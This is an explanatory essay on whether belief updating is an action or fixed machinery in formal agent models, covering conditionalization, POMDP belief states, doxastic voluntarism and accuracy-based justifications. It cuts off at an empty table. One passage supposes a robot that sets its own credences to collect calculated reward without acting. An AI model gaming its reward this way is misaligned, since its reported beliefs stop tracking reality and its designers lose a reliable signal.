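# Is belief updating an action or part of the machinery that selects actions?

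## What do "updating", "action" and "machinery" mean in a model of an agent?

Belief updating is the change in an agent's beliefs when it takes in new evidence. Decision theorists study how an agent's choices should follow from its beliefs and values, and formal epistemologists use probability theory to study when beliefs are rational. Both usually describe updating with a formula that takes the old beliefs and the evidence and returns the new beliefs. The formula does not specify whether the change is something that happens in the agent, like a pupil narrowing in bright light, something the agent does, like picking up an umbrella, or the carrying out of a plan the agent made before the evidence came in. Theorists have built models on each of these assumptions, and what counts as a rational agent depends partly on the assumption chosen.

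Decision theorists use "agent" to mean an entity "capable of deliberation and action" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*). They usually mean an individual person. Computer scientists also use the word for robots and programs.

### States, acts and expected utility

Someone going for a long walk has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses this example to introduce the three parts of a decision problem. *States* are facts outside the agent's control that affect how the choice turns out, in this case rain or dry weather. *Acts* are the agent's options, which the encyclopedia describes as "in some sense, things that she can do". Here they are taking the umbrella and leaving it. *Outcomes* are what the agent cares about for its own sake, such as walking home wet. Each act in each state gives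 one outcome, and the outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values it.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

The best outcome for the agent is to stay dry without carrying an umbrella, and the worst is to get soaked. Taking an umbrella is tolerable whether or not it rains, but slightly worse if it doesn't.

The agent does not know which state is actual. It has a *credence* in each state, which is a degree of belief represented by a probability between 0 and 1. Most theorists hold that rational credences obey the laws of probability, so they add up to 1 over a complete set of exclusive possibilities. On this view, if a rational agent's credence in rain is 0.3, its credence in dry weather is 0.7.

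The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent's credence in rain is p, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 2p, and leaving it has 10(1 − p), or 10 − 10p. Taking it has the higher expected utility when p is greater than 0.5. At a credence of 0.3, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.6 and leaving it has 7, so the agent leaves it at home.

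The threshold of 0.5 depends on the sizes of the gaps between the payoffs, not just their order. If a dry walk with free hands were worth 20 instead of 10, the order of the four outcomes would stay the same, but the threshold would rise to about 0.73. Carrying an umbrella neither affects the weather nor provides evidence about it. Decision theorists disagree about how to compute expected utility when an act is evidence about the state, but their rival definitions give the same result in a case like this one.

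### Conditionalization

A barometer in the hall reads either "low" or "high". The chance that it reads "low" is 0.8 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if the day will be dry. Multiplying the chance of each reading in each kind of weather by the agent's credence in that weather gives a credence for every combination of weather and reading.

| | Reads "low" | Reads "high" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
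| Dry | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The agent looks and sees "low". The standard rule for what should happen next is *conditionalization*: on learning E, the new credence in any proposition A equals the old credence in A given E. In symbols,

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A \text{ and } E)}{P_{\text{old}}(E)},$$

as long as the old credence in E was above zero. The credences before the evidence are the *prior* and those after it the *posterior*. E has to be everything the agent has just learned, not a convenient part of it.

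The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the calculation into two steps. The first sets to zero the credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out, which here empties the "high" column. The second multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. The surviving entries are 0.24 and 0.14, and dividing each by their total of 0.38 gives 0.632 for rain and 0.368 for dry weather. The ratio between these entries is still 12 to 7, as it was before the reading, because both possibilities are compatible with "low" and seeing "low" gives no further reason to change it. The 0.8 and 0.2 were already used to fill in the table. If the barometer had read "high", the same steps would have given a credence in rain of 0.06 divided by 0.62, or 0.097.

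So the posterior probability of rain is 0.632 after "low" and 0.097 after "high", and the threshold for taking the umbrella lies between them. After "low", the agent expects about 5.3 from taking the umbrella and 3.7 from leaving it, so it takes the umbrella. After "high", it expects about 4.2 from taking it and 9.0 from leaving it, so it leaves the umbrella at home.

Conditionalization is one *update rule* among many. An update rule is any function from old credences and evidence to new credences, even one that returns 0.3 whatever the barometer reads, or one that jumps to certainty of rain at every "low". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a sensible rule that extends conditionalization to uncertain evidence. Suppose the hall is dim, and a glance leaves the agent with a credence of only 0.8 that the needle is at "low". Jeffrey's rule keeps the two conditional credences fixed and weights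 them by the new credence in each reading, which gives 0.8 × 0.632 + 0.2 × 0.097, or about 0.52, just high enough for the agent to still take the umbrella.

Some computer scientists who study all-or-nothing belief use "update" only when the world has changed, and "revision" when new information arrives about a world that has not. Bayesian writers use "update" for both, so in their usage the barometer reading leads to an update even though the day's weather has not changed.

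### Looking is not updating

Before its credences changed, the agent walked into the hall and looked at the instrument. Looking is an action on any account, because the agent could have skipped it, it takes time, and we can compare its expected utility with that of other uses of that time.

In the example, without the barometer, the agent leaves the umbrella at home and has an expected utility of 7. If it looks at the barometer, takes the umbrella after "low" and leaves it after "high", its expected utility by its prior is 0.24 × 6 + 0.14 × 4 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.56 × 10, or 7.6. Looking therefore adds 0.6, and the agent should look whenever the trouble of doing so lowers its utility by less than that. This is an instance of a general theorem, which Brian Skyrms states in *The Value of Knowledge* for the decision theory of the statistician L. J. Savage: by the agent's prior, the expected utility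 of an informed decision is never lower than that of an uninformed one.

The theorem assumes that the agent learns by conditionalization. Without that assumption, the gain of 0.6 can disappear. Imagine an agent that looks at the barometer and keeps its credence at 0.3 regardless. It leaves the umbrella at home after either reading, so its expected utility is 7 and it gains nothing by walking to the hall. An agent that moved its credence the wrong way, so that it took the umbrella after "high" and left it after "low", would do much worse, with an expected utility of 4 by the same prior. The value of looking depends on how the credence changes afterwards, which Skyrms takes as given.

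An agent can also have evidence to update on without having acted to gather it, as when someone shouts the reading up the stairs unasked. In every version of the example, the weather and the instrument determine the reading, so even an agent that chooses to look can't choose to see "low".

That settles whether looking is an action, but it leaves open whether the next step, from "the needle is at low" to a credence of 0.632, is an action or part of the machinery that selects actions.

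### Where the step can sit

In many models, updating happens automatically. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot that finds its way around an office building with unreliable wheels and sensors. Its controller has two parts. A *state estimator* takes the robot's last action, its current observation and its previous credences about where it is, and computes new credences by probability theory. A separate component uses those credences to produce the next action. In a small example, there are four positions in a row, one of them the goal, and the robot starts with a credence of one third in each of the other three. It tries to move east, a move that goes the wrong way one time in ten, and does not see the goal. The estimator then changes the three credences to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

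The robot's possible actions in such models can include reading a sign or asking for directions, and Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Updating belongs instead to the *fixed machinery*, the parts of an agent model that run without the agent's own decision procedure having selected them. An umbrella-carrier modeled this way has two possible actions, taking the umbrella and leaving it, and the 0.632 is already available when it chooses between them.

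A modeller can instead make the new credence itself an option. When the needle is at "low", the agent chooses whether to move its credence to 0.632, keep it at 0.3, raise it to 1, or adopt some other value. Updating is then an act in the full sense, because the agent compares it with alternatives and could have picked one of them. To compare them, the agent needs a standard of value. The results of the walk provide little basis for comparison, because every credence above 0.5 leads to the same walk with the same umbrella. Theorists who model updating this way therefore often value *accuracy*, the closeness of a credence to the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. If it rains, a credence of 0.632 is more accurate than 0.3; if it stays dry, it is less accurate. Since the agent does not know which will happen, it also needs credences to weigh the two cases, and the modeller has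 to specify whether these are the ones it held before the reading or some others.

The agent can also make its selection earlier, while it is still on the stairs and either reading is possible. It then selects a whole *policy*, a function that specifies what to do for each possible observation. "Go to 0.632 on low and to 0.097 on high" is one policy, and "stay at 0.3 on both" is another. The agent can rank them using its prior over the four cells of the table, for instance by how accurate it expects its credences to be under each. A policy doesn't have to involve credences. "Take the umbrella on low, leave it on high" is also a policy, and an agent that chose it on the stairs could carry it out without updating.

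The agent takes the umbrella after "low" whether the 0.632 came from machinery, from a choice in the hall or from a plan made on the stairs. The placements differ in what we can criticise when the agent fails to update. Suppose the needle is at "low" and the agent's credence stays at 0.3. If updating is machinery, the agent has malfunctioned, though its decision to leave the umbrella may be faultless given that credence. If updating is an act, the agent chose to keep its credence at 0.3, and may have chosen badly. If updating is a policy, either the plan was poor or the agent failed to carry out a good one.

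The standard wording of the theory does not settle whether updating is an action or part of the machinery that selects actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology, conditionalization requires that credences change *as if* the agent had followed the steps of zeroing and rescaling, and any other procedure with the same result would also do. Similarly, according to the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory*, maximizing expected utility is a way to assess the results of decision procedures, and rational agents need only act as if they maximized it. Both requirements apply to results, which could come from a reflex, a choice or a plan.

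Philosophers distinguish an "act version" of conditionalization from a "plan version". The act version concerns how an agent's credences change once it has the evidence. The plan version concerns what the agent plans at a single time, and says that if it has a plan for how to respond to learning E, that plan ought to be to conditionalize on E. The plan version fits the policy placement fairly well. The word "act" can mislead, because here it only means that the change is actually made rather than planned. It doesn't imply that the agent chose its new credence from a set of options, so a robot with a built-in state estimator can fully satisfy the act version.

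### Two questions

Where updating belongs in a model may depend on what the model is for. Engineers building a robot, philosophers trying to justify conditionalization and theorists asking whether an agent will keep to its plans may have good reason to put it in different places. An argument for conditionalization that works when the agent chooses a policy on the stairs may not work when the agent is standing in the hall and can see the needle. In some cases, unlike that of the weather, holding a belief also helps to make it true or false.

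The other question concerns the theory of updating itself. The umbrella-carrier has credences about rain and barometers, and it could also have a credence in the claim that conditionalization is the correct way to respond to a barometer. It might be 90% confident in this claim, then become less confident after encountering an argument against it. That drop in confidence is a change of belief in response to something learned, so some rule has to govern it. The obvious candidate is conditionalization, which the agent has just begun to doubt.

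## Why is updating usually treated as fixed machinery?

Most formal models of agents treat updating as part of the fixed machinery. This makes the mathematics of planning much simpler, and Savage's theory of preference seems to leave the agent nothing to decide once it has the evidence. People also do not seem able to choose their beliefs the way they can choose to pick up an umbrella.

### The belief-state formula

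Planning researchers usually model a robot like the one in the office building with a *partially observable Markov decision process*. In this model the world is always in one of a set of states, and the agent cannot see which. At each step the agent takes an action, the state changes with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward and an observation. It keeps a *belief state*, b, which assigns a credence to every possible state. Kaelbling and colleagues compute the next belief state, b′, as follows:

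$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

b(s) is the old credence in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′. The sum over all the ways of arriving at s′ gives the credence in s′ after the action but before the observation. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o if the action has led to s′. The denominator is the overall probability of observing o, which is the same for every s′ and makes the new credences add up to 1. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) calls the two stages *prediction* and *correction*. Together they amount to conditionalization with an extra step for a world that changes between observations.

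In Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor of four positions, the goal is the third. After moving east once and not seeing the goal, the robot has credences of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 in positions 1, 2 and 4. Suppose it moves east again and still does not see the goal. It can be at position 4 only if it was already there and ran into the end wall. Moves go the right way nine times in ten, so the sum for position 4 is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The robot never sees the goal from position 4, so O is 1. The overall probability of not seeing the goal is 0.55, so the new credence in position 4 is 0.405 / 0.55, or about 0.736.

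The robot chooses only one of the quantities in this formula, the action a. The designer sets T and O, b comes from the previous step, and o comes from the world. In *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025), the update is an operator that takes b, a and o and returns b′. A policy takes a belief state and returns probabilities for actions, so belief states are never among the options it selects from.

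This arrangement saves a great deal of work. The robot has only its history to go on, the growing list of what it has done and seen. But a correctly computed belief state is a *sufficient statistic* for the history, which means that once the robot has the belief state, the full history adds no information about where it is. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) states that an optimal policy therefore depends on the history only through the belief state. A planner can then treat belief states as if they were the states of a fully visible world.

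The method works only if the agent can't choose b′. A planner that works with belief states calculates the reward for an action by averaging its rewards in the possible states, weighted by the agent's credences. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that the agent can appear to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that a correct state estimator makes the credences match the true probabilities, so the average is the agent's true expected reward. That reply fails if the robot can set b′ itself. A robot at position 4 could then collect the full calculated reward by raising its credence in position 3 to 1, and it would have no reason to move.

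### Agents without a belief state

An agent can also do well with no belief state to update. In *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, Poole (1996) describes a robot that has to get into a laboratory whose door is probably locked. The key is in room 101 with probability 0.65, and otherwise in room 123. The robot gains 1000 units of utility for getting in, loses 1000 for falling down the stairs on the way, and keeps whatever is left of its 200 units of resources. One plan is to go to room 101 and check the key sensor. If the sensor responds, the robot picks up the key and takes the long way to the door, which avoids the stairs. If not, it fetches the key from room 123 first.

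Whoever evaluates this plan has to average over the key's possible locations and the sensor's possible failures. The robot that carries it out reads the sensor and keeps its place in the program, without computing any probabilities. Poole says an optimal agent may maintain a belief state and update it by Bayes' rule, "but it does not have to".

Kaelbling and colleagues make a similar point about *policy trees*, which specify a first action and the next action after each possible observation. Once the planner has found the best tree for the starting belief state, the robot can follow it without updating. They add that this may be an inefficient way to represent a complex policy. In the corridor, with two possible observations at each step, a tree for twenty steps has just over a million nodes, while a belief state has four numbers however long the robot has been moving.

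So the case for the formula is partly that it is economical. An agent's credences have to change according to the formula if they are to summarize its history, but an agent can behave well without having credences at all.

### Passive agents

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, study all-or-nothing belief and also give the agent no choice about what it believes. Their agent starts with a *prior plausibility*, an ordering of possible histories of the world by plausibility. Its internal state is the sequence of observations it has made. At each time it discards the histories that its observations rule out and believes whatever is true in the most plausible remaining histories. Two agents with the same prior and the same observations therefore have the same beliefs.

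Friedman and Halpern say that their definition "essentially assumes that the agent is *passive*", meaning that it observes the world without influencing it. The assumption matters because what an observation indicates can depend on what the agent has just done. A loud noise is usually a surprise, but not to an agent that has just pulled the trigger of a gun.

An agent that chooses its actions may still have no choice about its beliefs. In *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, Hunter and Delgrande (2011) model an agent that can dip litmus paper into a beaker to find out whether it contains an acid or a base. Two fixed operations then determine what the agent believes. The first replaces each state the agent considered possible with the state that dipping the paper would produce. The second incorporates what the agent sees. If the paper turns red, the agent concludes that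 the beaker contains an acid and that it did so before the dip.

Fixed operations can work well in some cases and poorly in others. Suppose an agent dips what it believes is litmus paper, expecting it to turn red or blue, and the paper stays white. The sensible conclusion is that the paper was never litmus paper, so the agent has to revise a belief it held before dipping. Applying the two operations in order does not guarantee this, so Hunter and Delgrande turn each observation into a condition on the agent's initial beliefs.

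Friedman and Halpern discuss a woman who parks her car with a full tank and goes indoors. Her husband also has the keys. Later she finds the car where she left it, and then she notices that the tank is no longer full. The standard operation for beliefs about a changing world, as Friedman and Halpern model it, assumes that unusual events happen as late as possible, so she would conclude that the fuel vanished in the last few moments. Most people would find it much more natural for her to revise her beliefs about the earlier period and suppose that her husband borrowed the car. Friedman and Halpern ask how an agent knows which operation is right. If updating is fixed machinery, the modeller has to choose the operation before the agent sees anything.

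### Savage's conditional preferences and Hacking's gap

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) suggests another reason to think updating involves no decision. Savage starts with an agent's preferences between acts and derives its credences from them. He also defines preference *given an event* B. An agent prefers act f to act g given B if it prefers f to g once we alter the acts so that their outcomes match wherever B is false.

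The umbrella-carrier on the stairs can make this comparison before it looks at the barometer. Suppose it gets a utility of 5 whenever the barometer reads "high", whichever act it chooses. By its prior, taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5.1 and leaving it has 4.5, so the agent prefers to take the umbrella given "low". If we replace the 5 with another number, both totals change by the same amount, so the preference stays the same. Savage's *sure-thing principle* requires this of all rational preferences.

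An agent's preferences given "low" also determine its credences given "low", including its credence of 0.632 in rain. Savage offered the definition to make sense of what an agent would prefer if it knew that B was true. On that reading, we can work out the agent's response to the barometer from the preferences it already has, so it has nothing left to choose in the hall.

In his 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, the philosopher Ian Hacking identified a gap in this reasoning. While the agent is still on the stairs, it has both its preference given "low" and its credence of 0.632 in rain given "low", which is the ratio of two credences it holds at that time. The probability axioms constrain the credences an agent holds at one time, but they do not relate those credences to the ones it holds later.

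The agent that sees "low" and keeps its credence in rain at 0.3 can be coherent both before and after the reading. On the stairs, its credences obey the axioms. In the hall, its credences of 1 in "low", 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in dry weather obey them too. The agent would violate the axioms if it also kept a credence of 0.632 in rain given "low", because once it is certain of "low", that credence must equal its credence in rain. It avoids the violation by giving up the 0.632 at the moment it becomes certain of "low". Hacking made the same point with bets. Someone who cancels their old betting odds when they announce new ones has not offered a set of bets that guarantees their own loss.

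The missing premise, which Hacking called the *dynamic assumption*, is that the agent updates by conditionalization. Philosophers have since defended it with arguments from betting losses or accuracy, which need premises beyond the axioms.

The belief-state formula depends on the same assumption. Kaelbling and colleagues say that it follows from basic probability theory, and all of the derivation does except the first line, where they set the robot's next credence in s′ equal to the probability of s′ given the observation, the action and the old belief state. They can defend this step for a robot by assuming that its designer has given it a correct model of the world, so that its credences match the true probabilities. A person deciding how to respond to a barometer has no guarantee that their model is correct.

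Philosophers also disagree about which rule the machinery should follow. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, objects that conditionalization is *rigid*, meaning that learning E leaves all credences given E unchanged. He prefers a non-rigid rule for cases where an agent learns that E is true and, in doing so, changes its view of what makes E true. For example, "Somebody is at home" could be true because Ann is in or because Ben is, and the way the agent finds out may make one of these more likely. A defender of conditionalization could answer that such an agent has learned more than E and should conditionalize on everything it has learned.

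### Can people decide what to believe?

*Doxastic voluntarism* is the view that people have voluntary control over their beliefs. Direct control would be like the control people have over raising an arm. Indirect control, which is common, works through other actions. Someone who wants to believe that the hall light is on can switch it on and look. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to take part in religious services until belief came. Philosophers mainly dispute whether anyone has direct control, for example whether a person looking at the barometer could come to believe that it will rain simply by deciding to.

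Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that acquiring beliefs at will is impossible in principle, not just beyond human powers. To believe something is to regard it as true. Suppose someone could acquire beliefs at will, whether or not the beliefs were true. If they knew they had acquired a particular belief this way, they would know that it had no connection with the facts, and they could no longer regard it as a belief. So while they held a belief, they could never know that they had acquired it at will. But someone with this ability would have to know that they had it. Williams doubted that anyone could know this if, every time they used the ability, they had to believe that they hadn't used it.

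The last step can be challenged. In 1990 Jonathan Bennett described an imaginary community, the Credamites, who can acquire a belief at will and then forget that they did. A Credamite could know that members of the community do this without being able to tell which beliefs came about that way. If Credamites are possible, Williams's argument shows at most that nobody can acquire a belief at will and remain fully aware of having done so.

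William Alston made a more modest claim in a 1988 paper on epistemic justification. He regarded people's lack of control over their beliefs as a fact about human psychology and left open whether it was also a necessary truth. He asked readers whether they could start believing, at that moment, that the United States was still a colony of Great Britain if someone offered them an enormous sum of money. He answered that people have no such power. They can influence their beliefs over time by choosing what to read or whom to listen to, but only weakly and unreliably. Alston concluded that justified belief cannot be a matter of fulfilling one's duties, because people only have duties about what they can control.

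Pamela Hieronymi agrees that people cannot believe at will, but she argues that they are still responsible for their beliefs. In papers beginning in the mid-2000s, she argues that to believe something is to have settled a question. Someone who believes that it will rain has answered the question of whether it will, and because the answer is their own, other people can ask for the reasons behind it and criticise those reasons. Her view also explains why belief is not voluntary. An offer of money is a reason to want to believe that it will rain, but it has no bearing on whether it will, so it can't settle the question.

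If she is right, "machinery" is a slightly misleading word for human belief, because we can ask people for their reasons for believing something, but not for their reasons for narrowing their pupils in bright light.

### Levi's two kinds of expansion

The philosopher Isaac Levi treated some changes of belief as automatic and others as decisions. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and later books, he described agents that have *full beliefs*, which they treat as certain, and credences about whatever those beliefs leave open. An agent *expands* when it adds a full belief.

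In *routine expansion*, the agent commits in advance to a procedure, such as trusting its own eyes or a reliable witness, and adds whatever beliefs the procedure produces. For example, an agent that looks at a barometer comes to believe fully that it reads "low". The agent does not compare this belief with alternatives, and the belief may contradict something it already believed.

In *deliberate expansion*, the agent decides which of several possible answers to a question to add to its beliefs. Having seen "low", the umbrella-carrier could fully believe that it will rain, fully believe that it will stay dry, or suspend judgement. A stronger answer gives more information but is more likely to be false. Levi's rule scores each answer as the agent's credence in it minus q × m, where m is smaller for more informative answers and q, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the agent's boldness. If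 rain and dry weather are equally informative, m is 0.5 for each and 1 for suspending judgement. Rain then scores 0.632 − 0.5q and suspending judgement scores 1 − q. The agent should conclude that it will rain if q is greater than about 0.74, and otherwise suspend judgement.

Levi held that full beliefs are *commitments*, in some ways like promises. People can commit themselves by a decision, and may then fail to think and act as the commitment requires. This was his answer to Alston's challenge about the American colonies, which may seem to count against deliberate expansion. Full beliefs in Levi's sense are some distance from the psychological states that Williams and Alston had in mind. Credences are still not a matter of choice in his theory, because they follow from an agent's full beliefs by a standing rule. The 0.632 comes from applying that rule after a routine expansion.

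### Malfunctions and bad choices

If updating is machinery, a theory of rationality needs separate norms for choice and belief. The norm for choice is to take the action with the highest expected utility given the current credences. The norm for belief is to have the credences that the correct formula gives. An agent can meet either norm while violating the other. Kaelbling and colleagues claim optimal behaviour only for an agent that has both an optimal policy for belief states and a correct state estimator.

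Suppose an engineer builds an estimator for the corridor on the false assumption that every move succeeds. After two moves east without seeing the goal, the estimator gives position 4 a credence of 1, when the correct value is 0.736. The robot then moves west, which is also the best action by the correct credences. About a third of the time it still won't see the goal, because the move failed or because it wasn't at position 4 before the move. The estimator gave this observation a probability of zero, so the formula divides by zero and produces no belief state. The robot chose the right action and could not have prevented the failure by choosing another, so the engineer has to correct the false assumption in T.

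"Malfunction" describes this failure well, but it fits people less well. When someone ignores a clear warning, we usually criticise them as we would for a bad decision, rather than just noting that something in them has stopped working. Hieronymi's account allows for that criticism without treating the belief as a choice.

### Does human psychology matter for other agents?

Alston's evidence is about what people can do, so it does not settle how to model an idealised agent. Decision theorists already give their agents abilities that people lack, such as having an exact credence in every proposition, and could also give them direct control over their credences. A programmer could give a robot an action that overwrites its belief state.

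Williams's argument concerns beliefs that an agent can acquire whether or not they are true, though he meant it to apply to any believer. An agent that picks the credence it expects to be most accurate is trying to get at the truth, so the argument does not clearly rule out this choice. It has more force against an agent that can adopt a credence for any reward. The belief-state model raises the same worry in practice. If a robot can set its credence in being at the goal to 1 because doing so raises its calculated reward, the stored number no longer carries information about where the robot is, and the robot can't use it to navigate.

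A designer therefore has good reason to keep updating out of the robot's control, but must still decide what kind of updating to build in. *Belief-State Engine*, which proposes adding a belief-state component to large language models that plan, notes that exact planning over belief states is computationally very hard when the number of steps is limited and undecidable when it is not. Many planners therefore use approximations, including approximate belief states. A designer can compare several estimators by how well a robot would do with each and install the best one. The robot then does not choose how it updates, although its designer chose the update rule from several alternatives.

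## Can a way of updating be justified as the best choice?

Philosophers have tried to justify conditionalization much as a designer would justify an estimator, by showing that an agent free to choose how to update would choose it. The timing of the choice matters. While the agent is still on the stairs and hasn't seen the needle, it has a good argument for conditionalizing on whatever it sees. Once it is looking at the needle, it cannot arrive at 0.632 by comparing credences.

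### Choosing a credence in the hall

A common measure of accuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which statisticians call the *Brier score*. For a credence x in rain, the score is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it stays dry, and a lower score means greater accuracy.

Suppose the needle is at "low" and the agent, whose credence in rain is still 0.3, is considering a move to 0.632. If it rains, staying at 0.3 gives a loss of 0.49 and moving gives 0.136. If it stays dry, staying gives 0.09 and moving gives 0.399. With the old credences of 0.3 and 0.7 as weights, the expected loss is 0.21 for staying and 0.32 for moving, so the agent should not move.

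Under the new credences of 0.632 for rain and 0.368 for no rain, the expected loss is 0.233 for moving and 0.343 for staying, so the agent should now move. But an agent that weights rain by 0.632 has already updated.

A little algebra shows why this happens. If the agent weighs the outcomes by a credence p, the expected loss of adopting x is

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every x, and the second is zero only when x equals p. So an agent that uses p as its weight always finds that p is the best credence to have. An accuracy measure is called a *strictly proper score* if, as here, an agent with probabilistic credences always expects its own credences to do better by that measure than any other fixed credences.

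With a strictly proper score, choosing a credence after seeing the evidence either changes nothing or is circular. If the agent calculates expected scores using the credence it already has, it will always choose to keep that credence. If it instead uses the credence it ought to have after seeing "low", it must already have a reason to think that this credence is 0.632, which is what the choice was supposed to provide.

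Other scores don't solve the problem. Suppose the agent measures loss by plain distance, so that a credence of 0.3 in rain has a loss of 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't. The expected loss of adopting credence x, calculated from the agent's old credence of 0.3, is 0.3 + 0.4x, which is smallest when x is 0. The agent would then become certain of dry weather whether the barometer read "low" or "high", or even if it had no barometer.

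Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, treat a change of credence as an "epistemic act" and reconstruct an argument by the philosopher David Lewis that an agent that expects another available credence to be more accurate than its own should, by its own standards, switch to it. They point out that this argument gives an agent no reason to avoid ties, where it expects another credence to be equally accurate. A score that allowed ties would let the agent in the hall change its credence without expecting a worse score, but would still give it no reason to move to 0.632.

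A more promising idea is to use the old credences but count only the cells of the table where the needle is at "low". We then minimize 0.24(1 − x)² + 0.14x², which is smallest when x is 0.24 divided by 0.38, or 0.632. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* gives the general result that conditionalizing on evidence E minimizes expected loss, as calculated with the agent's original credences and counting only the cases where E is true.

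This gives the right answer, but leaving out the "high" column is already the first step of conditionalization. A defender can reply that anyone making a decision ignores possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why the remaining possibilities should keep their weights of 0.24 and 0.14, which is the same gap Hacking found in Savage's reasoning.

### Choosing a rule on the stairs

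On the stairs, the agent has only one set of credences, so it doesn't have to choose which to use. It can compare whole update rules by working out the credence each rule would produce in each of the four cells and weighting the resulting losses by its prior.

If the agent conditionalizes, its expected loss is 0.24 × 0.136 + 0.14 × 0.399 + 0.06 × 0.816 + 0.56 × 0.009, or about 0.143. If it jumps to a credence of 1 after "low" and 0 after "high", it loses nothing when the barometer is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an expected loss of 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20. If it ignores the reading and stays at 0.3, its expected loss is 0.21, so conditionalizing is the best of the three.

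The agent used the same credence of 0.3 to decide against moving to 0.632 in the hall. The two verdicts are consistent, because a strictly proper score only guarantees that 0.3 looks better than any other fixed credence. Unlike a fixed credence, a rule can give different credences in different cells. Conditionalizing puts the agent at 0.632 in most of the cases where it rains and at 0.097 in most where it doesn't.

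Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that this result is general. They assigned an *epistemic utility* to each combination of credences and state of the world, and showed that conditionalization is the only update rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. Their proof is one of the main results of *epistemic decision theory*, which uses the tools of decision theory to evaluate credences and update rules.

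The proof takes the possible pieces of evidence one at a time. In the barometer case, let x be the credence that a rule gives after "low" and y the credence it gives after "high". Applying the algebra above to each column separately, the expected loss of the rule is

$$0.143 + 0.38\,(x - 0.632)^2 + 0.62\,(y - 0.097)^2.$$

The first term is the loss from conditionalizing. The other two are penalties for departing from it after each reading, weighted by how likely the reading is. Jumping adds 0.057 to the loss, and ignoring the reading adds 0.067.

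In general, let c be the prior, E₁ to Eₙ the possible pieces of evidence, and R(Eᵢ) the credences that rule R gives after Eᵢ. The prior credence in a state w in which the agent learns Eᵢ is c(Eᵢ) times c(w | Eᵢ), so the expected epistemic utility of the rule is

$$\sum_{i} c(E_i) \sum_{w} c(w \mid E_i)\; EU(R(E_i), w).$$

The inner sum is the value of R(Eᵢ) as estimated by someone with the credences c(· | Eᵢ). Because the score is strictly proper, this estimate is highest when R(Eᵢ) is c(· | Eᵢ). Conditionalizing therefore does best for each piece of evidence, and so best overall. A rule that departs from it after even one piece of evidence with a positive prior credence does strictly worse.

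The number 0.632 appears in this argument too, but without the circularity. On the stairs it is only the ratio of two credences the agent already has, so the agent can use it in the calculation without assuming that it will or should adopt 0.632 after "low".

### How much depends on the score?

The theorem requires a strictly proper score, and some natural scores aren't strictly proper. The table compares the three rules by two strictly proper scores, by plain distance, and by the utility the agent expects from its walk. The log score gives a loss of −ln x if it rains and −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't.

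| | Squared distance (loss) | Log score (loss) | Plain distance (loss) | Umbrella decision (utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.143 | 0.447 | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Jump to 1 or 0 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 | 7.6 |
| Ignore the reading | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 7.0 |

Conditionalizing comes first under both strictly proper scores, as the theorem guarantees, but the two scores give different second places. Jumping comes last under the log score, which gives an infinite penalty for being certain of a falsehood. Under plain distance, jumping comes first, so an agent that cared about accuracy in that sense would have reason to become certain of rain at every "low".

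So someone who defends conditionalization this way has to explain why plain distance is the wrong measure. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives an example. A ball will be drawn at random from an urn that contains one red, one green and one blue ball. An agent with a credence of 1/3 in each colour has a total distance from the truth of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. An agent with a credence of 0 in each colour has a total of 1. Plain distance therefore ranks the second agent as more accurate in every case, even though that agent is certain that none of the balls will be drawn.

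The example is a strong reason to reject plain distance, but it doesn't show that every acceptable score is strictly proper. The philosopher James Joyce gave a more general argument for propriety. He claimed that any probabilistic credences could be clearly rational, because an agent might learn that they match the objective chances. A score should not give an agent reason to abandon clearly rational credences. Blackwell and Drucker reply that some probabilistic credences could never be justified this way, such as those of an agent that is certain both that a proposition has a chance of 1 and that it is false. They conclude that Joyce's argument fails. Levinstein also doubts that reflection on accuracy alone leads to strict propriety, and he looks for its source in practical decisions.

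### What conditionalizing earns

Practical arguments for conditionalization are older than accuracy arguments. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence never lowers expected utility. Skyrms states this result for Savage's decision theory. The umbrella problem shows why the result holds. The table shows how much each reading contributes to each act's expected utility.

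| | Reads "low" | Reads "high" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
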